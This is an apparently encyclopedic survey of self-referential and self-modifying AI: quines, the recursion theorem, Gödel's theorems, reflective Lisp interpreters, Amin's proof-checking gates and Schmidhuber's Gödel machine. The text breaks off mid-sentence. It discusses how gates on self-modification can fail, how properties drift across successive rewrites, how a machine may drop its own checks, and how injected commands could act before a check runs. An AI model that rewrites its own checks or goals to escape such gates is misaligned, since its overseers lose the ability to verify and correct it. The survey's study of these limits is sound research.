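# Self-referential and self-modifying AI systems: what they require and how far they can be predicted

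## What self-reference and self-modification require

A self-referential AI system works with a description of itself, such as its own source code or a model of how it makes decisions. A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own code, parameters, goals or rules of reasoning. Its successor is either the changed version or a separate system that it builds to act after it. Interest in these systems goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces concrete algorithms to 1987, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a learning system that generates and evaluates modified versions of itself. Programmers now use large language models to build agents that edit their own prompts,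 tools and code.

Self-reference and self-modification can occur separately. A program that prints its own source code and then stops refers to itself but does not modify itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved its play through feedback, but its learning procedure stayed the same. Ren and colleagues class it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-referential one. A system that combines the two uses what it can work out about itself to decide how to change. Anyone forecasting its behaviour, including the system itself, then has to reason about a program that has not been written yet.

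### What a system can change

Most current self-modifying systems have a language model at their centre, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Ordinary software surrounds the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools that the model calls and stores notes between tasks. Ren and colleagues call this surrounding software the scaffold, and write the agent at time $t$ as

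$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the scaffold $\Sigma$ consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$. They leave out of the definition whatever vanishes when a task ends, such as half-finished plans and short-term working memory. A chatbot that changes its approach halfway through a conversation has altered only this passing state. If it saves a note that it will load into every later conversation, it has modified itself.

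Memory and prompts are the easiest parts to change, and a person can usually read the change and undo it. Changes to the code around the model have wider effects, since that code determines which tools exist, in what order things happen and which checks run. Changing the weights is slower, takes far more computation and shifts the model's behaviour across all its tasks. An agent can edit prompts and code itself, but it usually changes its weights indirectly, by producing examples, scores or critiques that a training procedure uses to produce new weights.

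This formula has no separate term for goals. Some designs state the goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. In a language-model agent, the prompt and weights together determine the goal, so an edit to either can change it unintentionally.

The last requirement is a rule for accepting changes. Every self-modifying system has a proposer, which suggests changes, and a gate, which accepts or rejects them. The proposer may be a search procedure, a language model or a person. Ren and colleagues write $A_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(A_{1:t}, \mathcal{E})$, where the update operator $\mathcal{U}$ takes the agent's history and the signals $\mathcal{E}$ that the agent produced by running, and returns the next agent. The operator has no time index, which amounts to assuming that the update rule stays fixed as the agent changes. They allow for an exception when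 an agent stores a routine that rewrites its own configuration. The routine is then part of that configuration, so "the operator can become part of its own operand". An edit to the gate deserves more suspicion than an edit to a prompt, because it affects which later edits the system accepts.

### How a program can contain its own description

It may seem that no program could hold a complete description of itself. The description would have to be about as long as the program, the program would have to include the description along with other code, and so would always come out longer than what it described. Programs called quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, show that the worry is mistaken. A quine takes no input and prints exactly its own source code, without looking up the file that holds it. Here is one in the language Python:

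```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The line contains two statements. The first stores some text under the name `s`. This text is a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the text itself belongs. The second statement fills that gap with `s` and prints the result. Python's `%r` inserts the text together with its quotation marks, and `%%` comes out as a single percent sign. The output is therefore `s = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(s % s)`. Together, these match the original line character for character.

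The program avoids an infinite regress because its template has a gap where a copy of the template would otherwise go. It uses the same text both as a plan to follow and as material to copy. John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, which he began in the late 1940s, relies on a similar division between a mechanism that builds and a symbolic description that the mechanism can copy.

Printing is only one use of the trick. Once a program has rebuilt its own text it can count the characters, search for errors or produce an edited version. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938, and Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, puts it informally in one line: a program can have access to its own code. To state it exactly, number all possible programs, and write $\varphi_n$ for the function that program $n$ computes. The sign $\simeq$ means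 that both sides give the same result or that neither gives any, since some programs run forever. Now take any computable recipe $f(x, y)$ that uses a program number $x$ along with an ordinary input $y$. The theorem guarantees a program $n$ such that

$$\varphi_n(y) \simeq f(n, y).$$

Program $n$ does what the recipe prescribes when given $n$, the program's own number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) gives small examples. With $f(x,y) = x$, the theorem yields a program that outputs its own number, which is a quine. With $f(x,y) = y + x$, it yields a program that adds its own number to its input. The recipe could also be "work on task $y$, and meanwhile look for improvements to program $x$".

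An equivalent version concerns rewriting. Let $f$ be any mechanical procedure that turns every program into some program. Then there is an $n$ with $\varphi_n(y) \simeq \varphi_{f(n)}(y)$, a program that behaves the same before and after the rewriting. The proof is short. Let $b(x)$ be the number of a program that, on input $y$, runs program $x$ on the number $x$ and, if that run ends, treats the result as a program number and runs the program with that number on $y$. Writing down $b(x)$ is mechanical, even where the run inside it would never end. The procedure "compute $b(x)$, then apply $f$" is therefore computable too, and some program $k$ carries it out. Set $n = b(k)$. Then

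$$\varphi_n(y) \simeq \varphi_{\varphi_k(k)}(y) \simeq \varphi_{f(b(k))}(y) \simeq \varphi_{f(n)}(y).$$

Self-description follows from applying the rewriting version to $s$, where $s(x)$ is the one-input program obtained by fixing $x$ in the recipe $f(x,y)$. For self-modification, the theorem implies that no rewriting procedure changes the behaviour of every program. It also shows that a program can use its own text without special machinery, but it doesn't establish whether the program can determine what that text does.

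### How a formal system can describe its own proofs

Some designs for self-modifying AI require a mathematical proof that a change is good before the system makes it. The proof must be about the system's own code and, often, its own later proofs, so the system's logic must be able to express statements about itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how ordinary arithmetic can do this, and that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

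A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference such that a mechanical procedure can check any claimed proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's device was to replace formulas with numbers. In the coding that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the mark ′ (for "plus one") has the number 2, and the equals sign has the number 5. The formula 0 = 0 thus becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Those numbers then serve as powers of the first three primes:

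$$2^1 \times 3^5 \times 5^1 = 2430.$$

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so factoring a formula's number always recovers the formula. For example, 18 is $2^1 \times 3^2$, and the exponents 1 and 2 encode the expression 0′, the system's name for one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a number as well.

Facts about proofs can now be stated as facts about numbers. An arithmetical formula $\mathrm{Prf}(x, y)$ holds exactly when $x$ is the number of a proof of the formula with number $y$. "Formula $y$ is provable" then becomes "some $x$ exists with $\mathrm{Prf}(x, y)$", abbreviated $\mathrm{Prov}(y)$. A machine can always check whether a given $x$ proves a given $y$, but no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof of $y$ exists.

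Gödel then constructed a sentence $G$ that a system $F$ proves equivalent to "$G$ is not provable in $F$". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading much into the common description of $G$ as a statement of its own unprovability, since the construction guarantees only that the two statements are true or false together. If $F$ proved $G$, it could verify the proof by arithmetic and would also prove "$G$ is provable in $F$", which contradicts $G$. So if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$.

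The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside $F$. Let $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$ be the arithmetical sentence stating that no proof in $F$ ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Given a modest amount of arithmetic, $F$ can prove that $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$ implies $G$. If it also proved $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$, it would prove $G$, which a consistent $F$ cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

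The theorem still allows consistency to be known. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, mathematicians can prove the consistency of many systems by other means, and one can add $\mathrm{Cons}(F)$ to $F$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system then cannot prove its own consistency.

### Five requirements

Logicians, programming language designers and AI researchers have each written about parts of what deliberate self-modification requires. The list below combines several of their points and is not a standard one.

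1. The system has a self-description that it can read.
2. It has a correct account of how that description determines its behaviour.
3. It has write access, with causal connection: a change to the description changes what the system does.
4. It, or someone else, has a way to judge a successor.
5. Someone has decided what stays fixed.

"Deliberate" matters here. A program that overwrites random bytes of its own file has nothing but write access, and it certainly modifies itself.

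Kleene's theorem shows that a program can always have a readable description of itself. A correct account of what that description does is much harder to obtain, and a quine has none. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that any real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. Because it is smaller than that world, it cannot hold a complete and detailed model of its surroundings. It may not fully understand itself or its goals either, and an agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor wants the same. Similarly, reading every weight of a language model gives a program little information about which behaviour would change if one weight were altered.

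Causal connection is a term from work on programming languages that give a running program access to its own interpreter. A program that edits a copy of its source code lacks this connection, because the edit doesn't change the program until something loads and runs the copy. An agent that rewrites its prompt file has the connection only if the scaffold reads that file again.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, represented its own problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could generate, alter and test, but its means of judging them were weak. Ren and colleagues, following an observation of Schmidhuber's, attribute much of its practical success to the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The user thus did much of the gate's job of deciding which changes to keep. An automatic gate needs some other evidence, or certificate, usually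 a proof, a test result or a statistical bound.

Designers have differed widely in what they keep fixed. Samuel's checkers program kept its whole learning procedure fixed, while Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, including the component that searches for proofs. A fixed test for accepting changes holds every later version to the same standard, including any mistake in that standard. Letting the system change the test may improve it, but may also make it worse, so that it accepts changes the old test would have rejected.

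### Three kinds of prediction

Predicting a self-modifying system can mean predicting its exact next output, whether it has some property now, or whether it will keep that property through later changes. An answer to one of these questions often tells us little about the others. For example, running a small program on a particular input can show what it does with that input without showing whether it ever crashes. A proof that it never crashes no longer applies once the program rewrites the code the proof covers.

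Programmers can expect a chess machine to win without being able to predict its exact moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, since anyone who could would be able to play at that level themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, says that this gave them a well-justified but abstract belief that the machine was "trying to win" and reasoning effectively to that end.

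Vingean reflection is reasoning about a system, especially one much like the reasoner, whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than they are. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the point to self-modification. If a parent system could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would know all the successor's choices, and the successor would not be any smarter. So a parent that builds something smarter must approve it on more general grounds. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive to a new city, where the traveller picks the route and trusts a later self to manage the individual steps.

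This argument rules out little beyond complete foresight. A parent can still test its successor on a sample of cases, and where a change only fixes a known bug, the parent may be able to work out the difference exactly. The argument also leaves open how good the general grounds are. Deep Blue's makers had designed its search themselves and knew what it was for, whereas the makers of a trained neural network have much less to go on. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that existing verification methods could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that the behaviour of an AI general running an entire war would be a very different problem.

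Deep Blue did not choose the program that would play its next game, so it is no guide to whether a property lasts when a system chooses its own successors. In such a system, the property lasts only if each version has it and accepts only successors that have it and follow the same acceptance rule. Small lapses at each step can add up to drift, the gradual loss of a property over several changes, each of which was accepted.

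The obvious way to establish such a chain is to prove something general about the successor. According to Arbital, the theory of such agents refers to a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, so the parent proves that *whatever* the successor does will be acceptable without working out what it will do. If the successor acts only on what it has proved, the parent needs to get from "my successor has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the parent does, and the parent's reasoning is sound. But a parent that could prove its own reasoning sound could also prove it consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) makes the restriction tighter. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents will have to rely on uncertain reasoning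 more than on formal proof, but they report that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to assign probabilities to logical statements.

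## Programming languages that can change their own interpreter

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Given `(+ 1 2)`, it looks up what `+` means, adds the numbers and returns 3. In most languages, a program can change its own variables but not the interpreter that runs it. Brian Cantwell Smith removed this restriction in 3-Lisp, a language he designed for his doctorate at MIT. His thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), shows how to build a system that can reason "effectively and consequentially" about its own processes of inference.

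3-Lisp is a dialect of Lisp, a family of languages in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. For example, the expression `(+ 1 2)` is a list of three items with the function first. A Lisp program can take such a list apart, alter it or build a new one, which makes it fairly easy to write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp.

### The reflective tower

The interpreter for a 3-Lisp program is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it needs an interpreter too, which is also a 3-Lisp program, and so on without end. This stack is called the reflective tower. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, and the interpreter's interpreter is at level 2. Since no computer can run infinitely many programs, an ordinary interpreter written in another language runs the program and behaves as the tower would.

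Programs use two operations to move between levels. Reification turns part of the running computation at one level into data at the level above. Reflection turns data at the upper level back into the running computation below. "Reflection" also names the practice as a whole, which Pattie Maes's *Computational reflection* (1988) defines as a system's reasoning about itself in a causally connected way.

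One of Maes's examples shows both operations. A 3-Lisp programmer can declare a function to be reflective, and calling it moves the program up one level. There the function receives the environment, which lists the current variables and their values, and the continuation, which represents the rest of the computation. Maes's function checks whether a variable has a value and, if not, sets it to 1. Suppose a program has to divide `x` by `y`, where `x` is 36 and `y` has no value. Ordinary Lisp would stop with an error. The reflective function finds `y` missing, adds it to the environment as 1 and resumes the division, which gives 36. If `y` is already 12, the function leaves it unchanged and the answer is 3.

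Maes explains causal connection through a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. The stored position and the arm are causally connected if pushing the arm changes the stored position and changing the stored position moves the arm. A reflective system has this kind of connection with its description of itself. In 3-Lisp the connection needs no extra machinery, because the self-description is the interpreter that runs the program. Maes contrasts this with a self-description made of statements, such as a time limit on a computation. The interpreter then has to compute how to satisfy them, and in 1988 nobody knew how far designers could make that work.

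In Brown and Blond, two successors of 3-Lisp, a program could use the interpreter only as a single function, with no access to its parts. *Duplication and Partial Evaluation* (Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa, 1996) describes a later language, Black, which gives programs finer control by splitting the interpreter into named functions that a program can replace one at a time. For example, `base-eval` evaluates an expression, and `base-apply` applies a function to its arguments. The instruction `exec-at-metalevel` runs code one level up, where these names are ordinary variables. In one demonstration, a program replaces `base-eval` with a version that prints each expression before passing it to the old `base-eval`. Evaluating `(cons 1 2)`, which builds a pair, then prints the whole expression, followed by `cons`, `1` and `2`, and returns the pair.

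Even in these languages, some kernel always stays fixed because, as Maes points out, a system can modify itself only so far and still run. In Black, the original interpreter functions are compiled for speed. A program can replace `base-eval`, but it cannot alter the original's internals. A change to level 2 therefore affects any replacement functions that users have written at level 1, but not the original functions there.

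### Why such programs are hard to predict

Reading a program's code is a less reliable way to learn what it does in a reflective language, because by the time a line runs, the program may have replaced the interpreter that gives the line its meaning. Maes adds that the levels affect one another, so nobody can understand one level from its own code alone. Reflection can also hide mistakes. In the division example, `y` may have had no value because the programmer mistyped a name, and the reflective function returns a plausible answer instead of reporting the error. Maes called for discipline in using reflection, but said that nobody yet knew what form it should take.

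Mitchell Wand formalized part of the difficulty in 1998. Programmers and compilers often replace one expression with another that means the same, such as `(+ 1 1)` with `2`. Two expressions are contextually equivalent if swapping them never changes the result of any program that contains them. Wand studied a small language with fexprs, functions that receive their arguments as unevaluated code. He proved that two expressions in this language are contextually equivalent only if they are identical, apart from the names of their local variables.

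A fexpr receives its argument as unevaluated code, so it can count three items in `(+ 1 1)` and one in `2`, even though both evaluate to 2. Any other difference in the text can also affect a result. In a self-modifying system, replacing a piece of code with a faster equivalent may change what the system does, because another part of the system may read that code.

Wand's theorem has narrower consequences than it may appear to. *Explicit evaluation* (2013), an essay by John Shutt, traces the result to two of Wand's choices. Wand compared only expressions that a programmer could write as source code, and his language evaluates every expression unless it is marked as data. Shutt's own system, by contrast, evaluates only expressions marked for evaluation. Many marked computations are then interchangeable, although two different pieces of source code still are not. Ordinary quotation in Lisp also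 treats code as data, but it need not cause the problem, since a preprocessor can remove it before the program starts. Under Wand's theorem, programmers can still prove facts about a particular reflective program, but they lose a general rule for replacing one expression with an equal one.

Lenat's EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to produce new heuristics, but its user had to weed out the bad ones by hand. It showed that a program can generate changes to its own methods well before anyone knows how to check them automatically. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin calls both EURISKO and the reflective languages "rich and ungovernable". She writes that researchers retreated to more limited tools such as macros, which usually rewrite code before it runs.

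### A gate that asks for proofs

Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, presented her paper at LICS, an annual conference on logic in computer science. She argues that reflection became unmanageable because checking the changes was impractical, and that checking them is now practical. Her scheme has a substrate, a proposer and a gate. The substrate is the system that changes, and it may be an interpreter, a set of logical rules or a collection of heuristics. The proposer must support each change with the evidence that the gate requires. The gate should be small and mechanical, because the scheme depends on its being correct.

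The strictest gates require a formal proof. They follow a pattern that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s with his LCF system, in which a large, untrusted program constructs a proof and a small, trusted one checks it. Lean, the proof checker that Amin uses, works this way. The untrusted program can be unreliable because a faulty proof fails the check and wastes only time. Language models suit this role because they can write many candidate changes and proofs.

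Amin distinguishes the gate's policy, which is the test each change must pass, from the guarantee, which is what stays true of the system after any number of accepted changes. For her main example, she builds a reflective tower modelled on Black in which programs can replace `base-apply`, the rule for applying a function to its arguments.

Normally `(2 3 4)` has no result, because 2 is not a function. The proposed rule treats a number in that position as an instruction to multiply, so `(2 3 4)` gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. It passes every other call to the old rule, so `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate accepts this change because it is a conservative extension, one that preserves every result the old rule gave. If $O$ is the old rule and $N$ the new one, then for every call $c$ and result $v$,

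$$O(c) = v \implies N(c) = v.$$

The proof has two cases. When the first item is a number, the old rule gives no result, so there is nothing to preserve. Otherwise the new rule passes the call to the old one, and the results agree. Conservative extension also holds across successive changes, because a second new rule that preserves every result of the first also preserves every result of the original. This property, at least, therefore cannot be lost gradually.

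A second proposal would double every numeric result. It turns `(+ 1 2)` from 3 into 6, so no valid proof of conservative extension can exist, and the gate refuses it. Amin's *lean-emerald*, a compact version of the system with its proofs, also runs the example with a gate that accepts everything:

| Expression | Original rule | Multiplication added | Doubling added as well, without a strict gate |
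|---|---|---|---|
| `(2 3 4)` | no result | 24 | 48 |
| `(+ 1 2)` | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The central theorem of *lean-emerald* extends the guarantee from single calls to whole programs. If a program that makes no changes to the tower gives a result on the original tower, it gives the same result on a tower that has changed only through the gate.

Conservative extension is a modest requirement, because it protects existing results but places no condition on new behaviour. A rule that made `(2 3 4)` equal 9 would pass just as well. The gate in Amin's *lean-green*, a version closer to Black, accepts any treatment of numbers in function position as long as all other calls go to the old rule. Conservative extension also rules out some changes that people would want, such as correcting a function that returns wrong answers, because they change existing results. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a more ambitious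 requirement, a proof that the change is useful.

### Changing the gate

Each boundary between two levels has a gate, and the level above stores that gate's policy as data. A program can replace the policy, but the replacement has to pass the gate one level up. That gate's policy can also be replaced, so no level is permanently fixed.

Amin's *lean-grey* contains a proof that this arrangement is safe if every policy in the tower, and every available replacement, accepts only conservative extensions. Under that condition, no program can break conservative extension at any level, however it combines changes to rules with changes to policies. Without the condition, the guarantee can fail. Amin constructs a counterexample in which a policy accepts everything and a program installs a rule that makes built-in operations return 0.

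Someone outside the tower therefore has to establish that the starting policies and their possible replacements are sound. Amin suspects that no program inside the tower could verify this, much as a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, but she has not proved it. Each level can check changes to the level below, but this leaves open how the level doing the checking is itself checked.

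*climber*, another of her programs, applies the scheme to a system of logic. A proposer offers a new axiom with a Lean proof that it is true, and the gate adds the axiom if the proof is correct. In one case the enlarged system can prove that the original was consistent, which the original could not do. The assurance again comes from outside the system, since Lean's logic is far stronger than that of either the original or the enlarged version. *climber* handles only simple propositional logic and takes only one such step, whereas logicians have studied long sequences of them.

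### How far the result reaches

These proofs are possible because the interpreters are small and have exact definitions. *lean-emerald* defines its evaluator in about 320 lines of code, and the library of definitions and proofs around it is roughly 3,600 lines. *lean-green* behaves more like Black but has weaker guarantees. Its main theorem covers only the first replacement of `base-apply`, and no theorem covers the complete program that collects and tests proposals.

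That program uses Anthropic's model Claude as the proposer, and it shows how a system can fail even if its gate is correct. Lean has to process the model's text before the gate checks the proposed change, so malicious commands in the text could take effect before the check. Amin states that this part is a demonstration and offers no security. She did close another gap, in which a proposal could switch to a laxer policy while it was being evaluated. The system now locks the policy before it evaluates the proposal.

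Work on verifying self-modifying machine code is also at an early stage. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026), a student project, provides machine-checked proofs for a toy program that rewrites its own instructions, but only a sketch for a realistic tool that patches running software. A language-model agent is even harder to verify. Its scaffold is ordinary code, so a programmer could in principle specify parts of it exactly, such as which files a tool may open. The model's weights have no comparable specification of correct behaviour, so a proof-checking gate would have no precise statement to check.

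Amin leaves several questions open even for systems with exact definitions. She asks how to define the meaning of a program whose language keeps changing, and how much a logical system gains when it repeatedly adds the claim that its earlier versions were sound. She also asks which equal expressions can still be safely exchanged once a gate controls the changes. So far *lean-green* shows that `((λx.x) 0)`, which applies a do-nothing function to 0, gives the same value as `0` under any of its policies, and that the two agree inside three particular larger programs. Wand's definition requires them to agree inside every possible program. Amin also calls for a theory of which substrates and gates can never work together, which leads to the general limits on checking arbitrary programs.

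## The Gödel machine: rewriting code only after a proof

Amin's gate requires a proof that a change preserves existing results, so a useless change can pass it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had proposed a more demanding condition two decades earlier. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The name refers to Gödel's self-referential sentences.

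### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on a computer whose clock counts steps from 1 to $T$, the end of the machine's lifetime. Its state $s$ is everything in its memory, including the current time, the latest inputs, the outputs and the software $p$. At the start, $p$ has two main components that run side by side.

One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world. It can be any program that earns some reward, such as a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. It doesn't have to be good, because the machine can replace it. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for worthwhile rewrites. It reasons from a set of axioms stored in the software:

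| Subject of the axioms | What they state | Example from Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Starting state | What the memory, including the code, contains at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond to outputs | Inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a known set |
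| Rewards and costs | What events are worth and what computation costs | Total reward rises by 3 when a certain input reads 11 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The expected sum of future rewards |

The axioms also include standard arithmetic and probability theory. The software can contain a full description of its own starting code for the same reason a quine can print itself.

Schmidhuber's typical utility function is

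$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $Env$ is the state of the environment and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The symbol $E_\mu$ is an average over possible futures, weighted by the probability distribution $\mu$ that governs how the environment responds. The sum starts at the present, so rewards already earned and time already spent do not count. A designer can choose a different formula, for example one based on the worst case instead of the average.

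### From search to rewrite

The searcher runs programs that output proofs. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques, and prefers them to writing out proofs one by one because a short program can produce a long proof. A proof technique can use six kinds of instruction. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line to free memory. It can also add an observation as a theorem without deducing it, such as the fact that certain bits of the machine's memory read 1001 at a certain time. The other two instructions store a candidate rewriting program, called *switchprog*, and check whether the proof has reached its goal. Only these instructions can change the proof, so it never contains an invalid line.

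A successful cycle runs as follows.

1. A proof technique stores a candidate *switchprog*.
2. It builds a proof whose last line is the target theorem, a statement that running *switchprog* at a time $t_1$ in the near future is worth more than carrying on.
3. The check instruction confirms that the last line has the right form and that enough time remains before $t_1$.
4. It changes a single bit, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*.
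5. *switchprog* rewrites some or all of the software, and the new software takes over.

The theorem refers to a future time because checking and switching take time themselves.

How long the search takes depends heavily on the order in which it tries proof techniques. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$ that shrinks with its length. In round $i$, it runs every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. Suppose the language has 10 instructions, so that a technique of length 12 has probability $10^{-12}$, and the technique needs 1,000 steps to output a useful proof. The search completes it after roughly $10^{15}$ steps, which takes about 12 days at a billion steps a second. If the technique has 20 instructions, the search needs roughly $10^{23}$ steps, or three million years.

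Schmidhuber proves that this search has an optimal order of running time, meaning that it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique would need, however hard the problems become. The constant is about $1/P(w)$, which is $10^{12}$ or $10^{20}$ in these examples. HSEARCH, an earlier general problem solver by Marcus Hutter, also has an optimal order of running time and an enormous constant, which it can never reduce because its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine can in principle rewrite its proof searcher to be faster, but it has to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof for that first rewrite.

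### The target theorem and its optimality

The target theorem is an inequality between two utilities:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

The expression $s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1)$ means the machine's state at time $t_1$ with *switchbit* set to 1, so the left side is the expected utility of running *switchprog* at that time. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the bit at 0, so that the old software keeps solving problems and searching for proofs. The machine has to prove which value is larger, but it doesn't have to calculate either one.

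According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a machine following this rule switches only when the present rewrite is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The value of carrying on already includes every rewrite that the old searcher would find later and what the machine would gain from it. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would be worth more than switching, so the inequality would be false and the machine would not switch.

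The left side covers everything the new software will do, including any rewrites of its own. Schmidhuber concludes that one proof covers all later levels of self-modification, whereas in Amin's tower each gate is subject to another gate above it. Critics have questioned whether a machine can prove this much about a successor that will act on its own proofs.

"Optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would go on to find, so it leaves out even an excellent program that the searcher would never reach. It measures value by the given utility function, and a machine with a badly chosen one will pursue the wrong goal just as rigorously. The result also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If they understate how often a robot's battery fails, the machine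 may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Finally, the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) relates this limit to classical results on what programs can decide about other programs. Schmidhuber is not troubled by the limit because he thinks humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That seems too quick, since engineers often adopt changes because they did well in tests, without proving that they help, and many of those changes are real improvements.

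Some useful rewrites do have short proofs. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine's first solver is AIXI(*t*,*l*), another of Hutter's algorithms. This solver spends a very long time preparing before it acts. If the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever repeatedly, and simple axioms describe this, a short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever.

### A worked example

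In an invented example, a machine runs for 100,000 steps and earns one point for each task it completes. Its solver needs 20 steps per task but takes turns with the searcher, so each task takes 40 steps in total. By step 40,000, the machine has completed 1,000 tasks. The searcher then generates a *switchprog* that would install a solver needing only 10 steps per task and delete the searcher. Installation would take 1,000 steps, leaving 59,000 steps, enough for 5,900 tasks.

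If the machine never switched, it would complete only 1,500 more tasks. The target theorem, however, compares switching now with continuing to search, and a machine that keeps searching might find the same rewrite, or a better one, a moment later. Suppose the axioms imply that no solver can finish a task in fewer than 10 steps and that every rewrite takes at least 1,000 steps to install. Then no later rewrite can improve on this one. For every 40 steps the machine waits, the old solver completes one task, while the new solver would have completed four. The machine can therefore prove that switching now is worth more than waiting.

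The proof might fail without the axiom about the fastest possible solver, because deleting the searcher could remove the chance of finding something better. A different *switchprog* could keep the searcher, but the proof would then have to cover any later changes the new version makes to itself.

This inequality leaves out the 40,000 steps that the machine shared between solving and searching, because they have already been used. Whether the search was worthwhile depends on how many tasks the machine completes over its whole life. A plain solver with no searcher would complete 5,000 tasks in 100,000 steps, while the Gödel machine completes 1,000 + 5,900 = 6,900. Had the proof arrived after about step 65,300, the machine would have completed fewer tasks than the plain solver. It would still have completed more by switching than by carrying on, unless the proof arrived in roughly the last 1,300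 steps.

The target theorem therefore prevents bad rewrites, but the machine can still spend a long time searching for a proof and find none, or find one too late to be useful.

### What an observer can predict

Someone who accepts the axioms knows in advance that the machine's first rewrite, if it happens, will satisfy the target theorem, but not whether or when it will happen. Running an exact copy of the machine with the same inputs would give the answer, but in general this means carrying out the same search.

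The content of the rewrite is just as open. Schmidhuber's examples range from a change in how the solver and searcher share time to a machine that spends 10 years of a 100-year life building itself faster hardware. If the best policy in an environment is to repeat one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A rewrite that serves the machine's utility function therefore need not make the machine more capable.

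A Gödel machine may even change its utility function or target theorem. As a safeguard, Schmidhuber has the machine evaluate any such change by its present utility function, so it cannot adopt a new one merely because the new one promises large rewards. This keeps out bogus goals, but it also tends to preserve a designer's mistake, since a correction must score well under the mistaken utility function.

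After a rewrite, the new software may have different axioms, a different check or no check at all. The original target theorem then covers later rewrites only indirectly, because the first proof had to take their consequences into account. The guarantee concerns the expected utility of the machine's whole future. It does not imply that any particular feature, such as a rule against certain actions, will survive.

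### Attempts to build one

In 2006, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementations of the Gödel machine existed yet, and that building one would probably require choosing the axioms and initial proof searcher carefully. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, later worked on the problem.

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) reports three difficulties with programming the original design. A utility function that adds up rewards over future clock steps is awkward to implement. The target theorem includes *switchbit* but does not specify how it relates to *switchprog*. It is also unclear where in the machine's state the model of the environment, the lifetime and the reward function belong.

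They dealt with all three by using continuations, the representations of "the rest of the computation" that reflective languages also use. In place of future clock steps, the new utility function $u_{\bar{s}}(s, c)$ gives the expected value of running continuation $c$ from state $s$. The revised target theorem names both alternatives openly:

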